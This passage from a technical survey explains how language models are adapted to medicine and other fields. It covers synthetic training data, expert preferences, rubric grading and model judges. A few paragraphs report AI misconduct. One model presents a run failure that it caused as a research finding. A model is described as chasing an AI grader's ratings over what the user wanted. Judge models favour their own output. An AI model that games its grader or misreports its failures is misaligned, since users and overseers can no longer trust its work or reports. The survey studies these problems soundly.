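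Some of those thousands of examples may be unnecessary if the model can also be trained by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that a minimal set of examples could teach a one-billion-parameter model the form of an answer, after which reinforcement learning improved its reasoning. But this method requires answers that a program can check, and a program usually can't check advice to a patient.

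There is less evidence from medicine. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) tested a method of selecting examples on MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers. Two models generally did better when trained on the selected 30% than on a random 30%. The results were mixed when compared with training on the whole collection. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did better with the selected examples on one set of exam questions and worse on two others. The discarded examples may still have covered useful medical knowledge.

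A thousand good examples can teach a model the style of a field if it already has the knowledge and skill. *Mix-CPT* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by training the model on documents first, then using only a few examples to teach it the format.

### Why fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts

A hospital with a new drug protocol might write a question and answer for each new fact and fine-tune a model on them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that training on new facts this way can encourage hallucinations. They first measured what Google's PaLM 2 already knew, using simple questions about people, places and works, such as where a town is located. The model answered each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown.

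They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the ones it already knew. Accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. The table shows the results when all the examples were of one type.

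| Facts in the training examples | Test accuracy at the best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's top answer was always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| The model's top answer was sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| The model was never right | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Learning the unknown facts made the model worse at test questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on these questions was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Across all the training sets, test accuracy fell roughly linearly, by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional tenth of the dataset that consisted of newly learned unknown facts. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question, so learning where unfamiliar towns are could lead to mistakes about who founded a company.

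The best training examples were facts that the model sometimes got right. Training on them seems to have taught the model to retrieve knowledge it had learned less well.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a set where half the facts were unknown, this raised the model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it declined to answer 41% of all questions. Overall, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 43% to 36% and the share answered wrongly fell from 57% to 22%, which would often be preferable in medicine. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding that may explain why this works. A fine-tuned model tends to respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses it learned for unfamiliar examples.

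The 2024 experiment used one model, now old, and very short answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated it with three newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and found the same pattern. They trained each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on other facts it already knew rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When it was trained only on known facts, its accuracy ended at about 96%.

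Kaplan and colleagues also revised the explanation. Gekhman and colleagues had suspected that the model was learning a general habit of answering without any basis. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random codes for names. After learning that Bergadena was in Greece, a model might start placing Milan in Greece too. Training on a million new facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 percentage points, while a million about places named with random codes lowered it by no more than 4. If the problem were only a habit of unfounded answering, both should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

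New facts therefore seem to interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. Facts about drugs could be prone to such interference because many drugs have similar names, such as ramipril and lisinopril, but the study didn't test drugs.

The same explanation suggests a remedy, called self-distillation. The researchers first trained the model briefly on known facts and kept a frozen copy as a "teacher". They then trained on all the facts with an added penalty:

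$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual next-token loss. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty plays a similar role to the reference copy in DPO. With it, forgetting of known facts fell from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

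On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, self-distillation reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7, and a judge model rated the responses no worse. Fine-tuning on new facts can avoid serious damage, but the ordinary method causes it, and developers need to test for it.

### Turning documents into questions and answers

Experts can write only a limited number of question-answer pairs, so developers often have a language model generate them from documents. Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues (2025) did this in *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* with French defence ministry documents and newspaper articles on defence, producing about 128,000 examples that included summaries and headlines as well as questions.

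Generating questions and answers from documents begins with splitting the documents into passages. Rousseau and colleagues split PDF files by page and web pages into pieces of up to 8,192 tokens, then discarded pieces under 350 characters. Splitting by page is easy but can separate a rule from its exception. If this happens in a drug guideline, the generated answer could sound certain but omit the most important condition.

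Next, a language model receives a passage and instructions to write a question and answer. For factual questions, Rousseau and colleagues required OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to pick out a fact and record its type, such as a date or place, along with the question. A fixed structure like this makes later checks easier. For some tasks they also varied the instructions, because a model otherwise tends to phrase everything alike.

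The third step is to check each pair against its passage. Developers can use another prompt to have a model judge whether the passage supports every claim in the answer, and whether someone without the passage could understand the question. Simple word filters miss many faults. Rousseau and colleagues removed questions containing phrases like "according to the" or "this document", but one remaining question was about the meaning of "the message" that General Leclerc's plane had carried, and nobody could tell which message that was without the source.

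Here are two pairs that a model might generate from the invented guideline paragraph on ibuprofen.

| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good | I have high blood pressure and a sore back. What could I take instead of ibuprofen? | You could consider paracetamol, or an anti-inflammatory gel that you rub on the skin. It's best to avoid ibuprofen tablets where possible, especially with a diuretic (water tablet), because the combination increases the risk of kidney injury. |
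| Subtly wrong | I have high blood pressure but don't take a diuretic. Can I take ibuprofen? | Yes. The risk of kidney injury comes from combining ibuprofen with a diuretic, so it is safe with other blood-pressure tablets. |

Almost every phrase in the wrong answer matches one in the guideline, so a check for shared wording would pass it. But the guideline advises against ibuprofen for all adults with high blood pressure, and a higher risk with diuretics doesn't mean there is no risk without them. The Japanese study described earlier found a higher risk during NSAID use in general. A checker has to determine whether the passage supports the claim "safe with other blood-pressure tablets".

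The next step is to remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find, but paraphrases require a comparison of meaning, and a generator readily produces many differently worded questions about the same striking fact. Developers should also separate test documents from training documents before generating any questions. Rousseau and colleagues separated passages instead, so a test question could come from the same document as a training question, a weakness they acknowledge.

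Finally, experts review a random sample. If a pharmacist checks 300 pairs and finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. A set of 100,000 pairs could still contain up to 1,000 wrong ones, so the pairs that could do the most harm, such as those about doses, merit a larger sample.

### Rewriting a few documents many times

Generated questions are one way to present a document's facts in different forms. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) note in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a model may need to be trained on hundreds or thousands of different forms of a fact to learn it, while a small collection of documents may state it only once. Their method, EntiGraph, uses a language model to expand the collection before continued pretraining.

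EntiGraph first lists a document's entities, which are its important people, places and concepts. It then prompts the model to write about how each pair or group of three is related in the context of that document. The ibuprofen paragraph might yield five entities: hypertension, ibuprofen, diuretics, acute kidney injury and paracetamol. These form ten pairs and ten groups of three, so three sentences would produce 20 new texts. A longer document with 40 entities would have 10,660 combinations.

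Yang and colleagues applied EntiGraph to 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 455 million tokens of synthetic text from these sources, then trained Llama 3 8B on it. The model's accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the sources, answered without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original texts alone made the model slightly less accurate than before, and training on simple paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph.

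Accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which knowledge consists of links between entities:

$$\text{Accuracy}(t)\approx p+C\Big(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

Here $t$ is the number of generated texts and $p$ is the share of links that the documents state directly. The links that can be deduced from the documents fall into groups, where $\mu(k)$ is the relative size of group $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that one new text supplies a given link in it. After 100 texts, the model has a 63% chance of having learned a link if $a_k$ is 1 in 100, but only a 1% chance if $a_k$ is 1 in 10,000. The model therefore learns links with a higher $a_k$ sooner, and accuracy finally levels off at a limit set by $C$. Links that can't be deduced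 from the documents never appear, however much text the method generates.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose its own study strategies for each document, such as making a timeline, drawing an analogy or testing itself, and then write a new text using each one. They generated about four billion words with each method they compared and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the results on obscure questions based on Wikipedia and questions about facts in companies' financial reports.

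| What the model learned from | Wikipedia questions | Financial facts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| No training, but the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

Results levelled off early with paraphrases and somewhat later with questions and answers, but were still improving with Active Reading at four billion words. However, putting the right document in the prompt worked better for finance, scoring 44.4% against 26.8% for Active Reading on the full set of financial questions, many of which also require reasoning.

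Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, which compared EntiGraph, Active Reading, paraphrases and generated questions on the same articles and books that Yang and colleagues used. All four levelled off by 700 million tokens, below what the model achieved with retrieval. The model learned more per token from questions and answers than from Active Reading when an 8-billion-parameter model generated both, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found. Han and colleagues suspect this is because their generated answers included short explanations. Accuracy was poor without them.

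When questions and Active Reading documents were mixed in equal parts, the model's score no longer plateaued, at least up to 700 million tokens, where it reached 67.0%, slightly above retrieval. The two seem to teach different things. Even questions about unrelated medical records helped the model learn from the articles and books, presumably because they gave it practice recalling facts. With a further refinement, the method beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and test. The tests included medical and financial ones. Combining the trained models with retrieval worked better still.

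The more elaborate methods may work well partly because they generate a lot of text. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses just seven fixed prompts, such as one for a case study and one for a teacher's explanation, and reports matching or beating both EntiGraph and Active Reading. In one test, increasing the number of generated texts per passage from 5 to 27 raised accuracy from 58.2% to 70.7%.

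The amount of text needed also depends on the model's size and training method. Han and colleagues estimate that to match retrieval, a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 100 times as much generated text as original text, and one with 1.7 billion needs about 800 times as much. *DKL* (2026), which uses a different training method, came within 2.24% of its best result using generated questions and answers with half as much text as the original documents.

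### How expert-written and generated data differ

Generated data is easily the better choice for quantity. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a collection of more than a billion generated instructions, about 10% of them medical. Generated data can also cover a document thoroughly. Lin and colleagues checked 100 test questions and found that, after about 75 generated texts per document, the text from every method contained most of the answers. Generated questions and answers had the highest coverage, but the model learned less from them than from Active Reading.

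Lin and colleagues think variety explains the difference. Their generated questions and paraphrases shared much more wording with one another than the Active Reading texts did. Experts tend to draw on a wider range of situations, but a few experts writing hundreds of examples will also repeat themselves. Zhou and colleagues found it laborious to write even 200 varied requests with good answers.

Experts also include things that the documents leave out. A pharmacist knows that patients often call a diuretic a "water tablet" and forget to mention painkillers bought without a prescription. Questions and answers generated from a clinical guideline are unlikely to include either detail. A generated dataset can therefore cover the documents thoroughly and still miss questions that patients ask.

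The two sources also produce different errors. An expert may be out of date or have an unusual opinion, but usually notices when an answer would be dangerous. A generator's errors look like the rest of its output, and one misread sentence may lead to the same mistake in hundreds of texts. None of these studies compares expert-written and generated pairs on the same questions, so it's hard to say how many generated examples would be as useful as one expert's answer. It is sensible to generate examples for broad coverage and have experts write the ones that involve judgement, such as when to ask a question or send someone to a doctor.

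### Exam questions and open answers

Training on exam questions can raise a model's exam scores without improving its ordinary answers. Exams are attractive as instruction data because they come with correct answers, but in a multiple-choice exam each answer is a single letter, and the loss is computed only on that letter. Take the question "Which of these drugs increase the risk of kidney injury when taken with ibuprofen?", with the options diuretics, antihistamines, laxatives and antacids. The model can learn to recognise "diuretics" among the options, or to rule out the others, without learning to mention the risk when a patient brings up a sore back. It also gets no practice in explaining the risk or asking which tablets the patient takes.

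Part of any gain may also come simply from learning to answer in the expected form, which strongly affected scores in Jeong and colleagues' tests of medical models.

In Rousseau and colleagues' tests, models were much better at recognising facts than recalling them. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on their generated examples raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about defence from 57.5% to 65.4%. Its accuracy on open factual questions rose from 5.6% to 9.2%, and the best version, also trained on the documents and newspaper articles, reached 13.2%. GPT-4o-mini, which had none of this training, showed a similar gap, scoring 69.1% on the multiple-choice questions and 9.6% on the open ones.

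This is only indirect evidence about exam-style training, because the examples included almost as many open questions as multiple-choice ones. The open questions were also harder to score well on, since guessing helped little and the answer had to contain the expected fact in an accepted form.

In law, too, models can do well on bar exams and still invent answers about local statutes and lower-court procedures, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) relied on multiple-choice exams in medicine, law and accounting, and leaves open whether models that score higher on them also do better on other tasks in the same field.

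A developer with a large bank of exam questions can still use it well by removing the options, rewriting each question as a client or patient might ask it, and adding an explanation to the answer. Han and colleagues' results suggest that the explanation matters a great deal. Answer length also matters. When colleagues outside Rousseau's project compared the adapted models' answers with other models', they often complained that the adapted models' answers were too short.

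## Expert preferences, grading rubrics and machine-made substitutes

An expert's answer shows a model what to write, but it contains none of the model's own mistakes. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a pharmacist's answers, then asks it ten times about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets. Three of the replies recommend a dose before asking which tablets the patient takes. More fine-tuning on the pharmacist's answers would reduce this mistake only indirectly, by making those answers more likely. If the pharmacist compares a reply that gives a dose with one that asks first, training can target the mistake directly.

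Comparisons also show which mistakes matter more. Training a model to imitate demonstrations can penalise a missing greeting as much as a missing warning about the kidneys. A pharmacist who prefers a curt reply with the warning to a friendly one without it puts safety above tone. A good demonstration would be both friendly and safe, so it couldn't show that priority.

All this works best when the replies come from the model in training and it keeps writing new ones, as the *WildReward* experiments showed.

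### How often experts agree

Forum votes also yield preference pairs, but with expert labels the developer chooses who judges and what they look for. The expert may pick the better of two responses, or may score each one separately, in which case the developer derives the preference from the scores.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes the second method in unusual detail. It deals with AI safety research, where, as with much medical and legal advice, no program can check which answer is better. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged 135 research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The proposals were grouped in sets of three on the same question. Four researchers judged each set, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and stating how confident they were, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

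The table shows how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two people in the other pair. Guessing would give 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Experienced people judging proposals in their own field agreed 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Baig and colleagues credit discussion and the confidence filter together for raising agreement to 68%. The filter seems to be essential, because agreement across all judgements did not rise after discussion. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so the increase from 59% before discussion could be due to chance.

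Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points helped more. For proposals on different questions, it raised agreement among confident judgements after discussion from 64% to 79%. The final test contains 92 pairs, and the estimated human agreement with its labels is 77%. Pairs with larger score differences are easier to judge, so a developer who filtered training data this way would get cleaner labels but lose most of the close calls.

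The discussions showed that researchers disagreed mainly because they had different views on whether a technique would work or because some had misread a proposal. Haste may have contributed, as the schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

Agreement is higher on everyday questions. Karouzos and colleagues had three people compare answers to 60 engineering questions and three compare answers to 60 cooking questions. The annotators agreed 69 to 77% of the time.

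### What disagreement does to a reward model

Suppose a share $p$ of experts prefer response A to response B. Averaged over their labels, the reward-model loss introduced earlier becomes:

$$L(\Delta) = -p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, which means $\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The ideal gap is 2.94 if 95% of experts prefer A, but only 0.12 if 53% do. In the second case, the reward model scores the two responses nearly equally, which is reasonable if they are about equally good.

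Careless labelling also shrinks the gap. If 95% of experts prefer A but one label in five is accidentally reversed, 77% of the labels favour A and the ideal gap falls from 2.94 to 1.21. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly, but training on its scores pushes a language model less strongly towards A. A trivial quality that experts label more consistently, such as neat formatting, could then outweigh the difference.

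Averaging labels doesn't resolve a disagreement between experts. Suppose half of pharmacists always want to ask first what tablets the patient takes, while the other half would recommend paracetamol straight away because it is usually suitable. The reward model will learn to favour whichever group labelled more pairs. A developer can detect this only by recording who gave each label, and preferably why.

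Many datasets have only one label per pair, so they contain no direct record of disagreement. A large reward model can then lower its loss by memorising the labels and making the gaps ever wider. Label smoothing, which Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, used, limits this by treating every label as slightly doubtful:

$$L=-(1-\epsilon)\log P(\text{A better})-\epsilon\log P(\text{B better})$$

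They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the loss is lowest when the model assigns 90% probability to the labelled choice. Smoothing adjusts every label by the same amount, whether the case is clear or disputed. On its own, it raised an ordinary reward model's average on RewardBench only slightly, from 80.0% to 80.7%.

### Getting more from a few expert labels

*GRAM* prepares a reward model with data that needs no expert. The model first learns to write two different responses to each request, without being told which is better, and then trains on preference labels. A language model can produce the unlabelled responses cheaply.

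The researchers tested whether these responses need to come from the right domain. The task was to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred. Every reward model in the table had 5,000 labels.

| Unlabelled response pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs, summaries removed | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs, some of them summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

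Data from the matching domain worked best, but unrelated data gave more than half the improvement. In another test, a version also trained on general preference labels reached 75.6% with 3,000 labels for summaries, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000.

This is promising for a hospital that can afford a few thousand specialist judgements. However, most people can judge a summary of a Reddit post, while judging a medical answer takes a specialist. Writing pairs of medical answers might teach a reward model what such answers look like without teaching it which of them would harm a patient.

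### Writing down the reasons

A rubric records some of the reasons that a preference label leaves out. The largest public example is HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the physicians who worked on HealthBench had practised in 60 countries and wrote 48,562 different criteria, about ten for each of its 5,000 conversations. Language models generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to expose models' weaknesses.

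Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles and asks what she should know about insulin. A response earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety, 6 for addressing her fear, 5 for explaining why she needs insulin and 4 for telling her to consult a professional about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical.

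A language model acts as the grader. It reads the conversation and the response, then decides separately whether the response meets each criterion. The score is the number of points earned divided by the number available:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,m_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0}w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j(x,y)$ is 1 if response $y$ to request $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a perfect response scores 1 and a harmful one can score below 0.

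### From a rubric to a training score

The same calculation can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. One suitable method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to the same request and training compares them with one another. Karouzos and colleagues give the central formula:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\eta}$$

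$G$ is the number of responses, $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, "std" is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if negative.

In the rubric for the ibuprofen question, the pharmacist gave 5 points for asking about the tablets, 4 for the kidney warning and 2 for suggesting a safer painkiller, and took off 6 for recommending a dose before checking. Suppose the model writes these four replies.

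| Reply | Points | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the tablets, warns of kidney injury and suggests paracetamol | 11 | 1.00 | +1.05 |
| Asks and warns, but offers nothing for the pain | 9 | 0.82 | +0.75 |
| Suggests paracetamol without asking or warning | 2 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen at once | −6 | −0.55 | −1.50 |

Training pushes hardest against the reply that recommends ibuprofen. If the pharmacist had set the penalty for that mistake at 2 points instead of 6, the ibuprofen reply's advantage would be −1.33 and the harmless paracetamol reply's would be −0.57. Training would then push almost twice as hard against the harmless reply. The weights therefore matter as much as the criteria, and an expert has to decide how bad each mistake is relative to the others.

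The model learns only from differences in score within the group. If all four replies earned 11 points, every advantage would be zero, so further training on a rubric that the model already satisfies would not improve it.

### Where a checklist goes wrong

One weakness is that a reply with a dangerous mistake can outscore a safer one by meeting more of the positive criteria. A reply that meets all three positive criteria but also recommends a dose of ibuprofen scores 5 out of 11, or 0.45. A reply that simply suggests paracetamol scores only 0.18, though it is much safer for someone on a diuretic. A developer can prevent this by giving any reply with a dangerous mistake the lowest possible score.

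A rubric may also turn one professional's opinion into a rule. The HEARTe pharmacist's refusal and suggestion of paracetamol would earn only 2 of the 11 points as an answer to this question, although many professionals would find it acceptable. HealthBench addresses this problem with a subset covering 34 important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed. A developer could train on such criteria and leave out the more personal ones, but would lose some detail.

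Checklists also tend to reward thoroughness. Inspect Evals reports that 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness and only 8% concern communication. A model trained on such criteria could learn to mention everything that might earn a point and bury an urgent warning among the details. The results of Spangher and colleagues suggest that some of what experts value may not fit into a checklist.

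A model's work can score well on a rubric despite a failure that spoils the whole piece. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, yet their work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models may have earned many of their points on the easier criteria.

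Errors by the grader add to these problems. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as HealthBench's grader and found that it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. When Inspect Evals used the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the grader, OpenAI's o1 model failed 20% of the criteria on which physicians agreed, compared with 8% in OpenAI's results. Inspect Evals graded only 250 conversations, so the grader may not be the only reason for the difference.

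In training, a model can also learn to exploit the grader's errors. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, but training on a flawed grader would encourage such behaviour.

### Models and physicians on the same rubrics

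Physicians who answered HealthBench's questions without AI scored 0.13. Those who could use models from September 2024 scored 0.31, and those who could use models from April 2025 scored 0.48, about the same as the 0.49 that those models scored alone. The low score without AI doesn't mean that the physicians gave bad advice, because busy doctors tend to write short answers, and a short answer can't meet ten criteria.

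In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on tasks that clinicians ask for help with, such as consultations, documentation and medical research. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians reviewed every example, so the rubrics depend less on one person's opinion. The scores below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians had unlimited time and access to the internet.

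| Who answered | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Three general models, all no longer the newest, matched or beat the physicians. The lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians calls for some caution because OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. That product can search millions of medical sources, but The Decoder points out that nobody has established how much of its 11-point advantage over plain GPT-5.4 comes from the clinical setup. The test also isn't a sample of ordinary practice, since about a third of its examples come from doctors who were trying to find models' weaknesses, and it deliberately includes extra difficult cases.

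If a general model's answers already score higher than physicians' answers on rubrics written by physicians, training the model to imitate physicians could lower its scores. Experts may contribute more by finding the model's remaining mistakes and judging how serious they are.

### Borrowing preferences from another field

A developer may have plenty of preference labels in one field but none in the target field. Karouzos and colleagues tested how well preferences carry over between fields, using base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. In one experiment, the labels were for summaries of Reddit posts and the goal was to summarise news articles. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each summary with one written by a person.

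The Reddit preferences also improved results on news. After fine-tuning on people's summaries of Reddit posts, Llama won 36.07% of the comparisons on news, and further training on the Reddit preferences with DPO raised this to 58.09%. The same step raised its win rate on Reddit posts from 59.57% to 89.87%, so the benefit was smaller on news but still large.

Text from a larger "teacher" model helped even more. The table shows Llama's results on news after fine-tuning alone.

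| Fine-tuned on | Win rate on news |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.96% |
| People's summaries of Reddit posts | 36.07% |
| The larger model's summaries of Reddit posts | 44.15% |
| People's summaries of news | 54.90% |
| The larger model's summaries of news | 83.37% |

Replacing people's Reddit summaries with the teacher's Reddit summaries added 8 points, and replacing them with people's news summaries added 19. Switching to the teacher's news summaries added 47, much more than the 27 points from the two separate changes combined. Using just a tenth of the teacher's news summaries gave a win rate of 83.68%.

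The 83.37% needs careful interpretation. To make preference pairs for news, the researchers labelled the teacher's summary as better than the human one every time, without anyone comparing them. The test then counted how often a language model preferred the trained model's summary to a human one. Training therefore encourages anything that distinguishes the teacher's writing from a journalist's, good or bad, and the test may reward it too.

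Llama got its best result from imitating the teacher's summaries, without using the preference labels. Also training it on the preference pairs with DPO lowered its win rate to 78.50%. Labels that always favour the teacher can't show a model when the teacher is wrong, which is the main thing an expert's labels would add.

Llama's summaries also lost most of their variety. Karouzos and colleagues had each version write 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured how much the 16 differed in meaning, with 0 meaning no difference. The version fine-tuned on people's Reddit summaries scored 0.46. Versions trained on the teacher's preference pairs with DPO and similar methods scored 0.07 to 0.08.

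The model's summaries of unrelated articles also became alike. Those of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began "The article discusses" and continued in the same pattern. About 10% of the model's summaries followed this template, close to the teacher's rate, compared with about 0.2% of those written by people. The judge did not lower the model's score for this. Consistency is useful when there is one right answer, as with a drug dose. But a frightened patient and a junior doctor need different kinds of reply, and a win rate may not show when a model gives them both the same kind.

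In another experiment, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on preferences from a forum for engineers and tested them on cooking questions. The win rate barely fell, partly because the judge accepted answers in an engineer's style. One model, asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, explained how they stop the fat from smoking and starting a fire. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers that didn't suit a cooking forum, the win rate of the Llama model trained on engineers' preferences fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. Win rates from a general judge can overstate how well a model has learned a field's standards.

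A developer can't assume that preferences about refusing one kind of harmful request will protect against another. When Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama by GRPO with a reward model that had learned from comparisons about cybercrime, only 39.5% of Llama's responses to requests about violence were safe. The figure was 95.6% when the reward model was trained on the teacher's responses to requests about violence.

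### Can a model replace the expert judge?

Karouzos and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people 62 to 80% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another. *TASTE* reports weaker agreement on questions that require expert judgement. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and no other model did better than chance.

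Fable 5 was less accurate when both proposals answered the same question, which is the kind of comparison preference training uses. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

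Fable 5 scored higher with more reasoning, rising from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. Newer models have not continued the improvement. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

Models may also favour their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own tasks. None met the standard it expects of employees, but the models preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more biased.

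The bias varies in strength. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models judging stories favoured their own model family only slightly. The bias is also hard to measure, because a model that prefers its own answer may be right. The Epoch result is stronger evidence of bias because the human work was better. In a specialised field, a judge with this bias would tend to label the expert's answer as worse, and training on those labels would move the model away from the expert.

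These findings are consistent with GPT-4.1's good record as a grader on HealthBench, because the task there was much narrower. Checking whether a reply asks about the patient's tablets takes careful reading, but choosing the better of two replies also requires knowing what matters most. It therefore makes sense for experts to write and weight the criteria, and for a model to check responses against them.

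A developer who still wants a model to make the overall choice can test it on a few hundred pairs that experts have labelled independently. Each pair should appear in both orders. Some pairs should compare the judge's own writing with expert answers that specialists consider better, since a judge that favours its own writing would do the most harm in those cases.

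## Combining the sources: order, proportions and forgetting

A developer who has guidelines, forum threads, a pharmacist's answers and some preference pairs has to decide what to use first, how much of each to use, and how much general text to add. The best evidence comes from experiments that start from the same model and change only the data. Each comparison needs another training run, so most of these experiments use small models.

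### Adding domain text from the start

Developers usually pretrain a model on general text and save the domain text for the end. In 2026 one team tested specialised pretraining, which also mixes the domain text into the pretraining data. The team used three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, mathematical proofs and symbolic music. It pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of them from one of the collections. It then trained each model on that collection alone until the loss on held-out domain text stopped falling.

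Even a small share of 200 billion tokens takes many passes through a collection of this size. The number of passes is

$$E=\frac{\delta T}{D}$$

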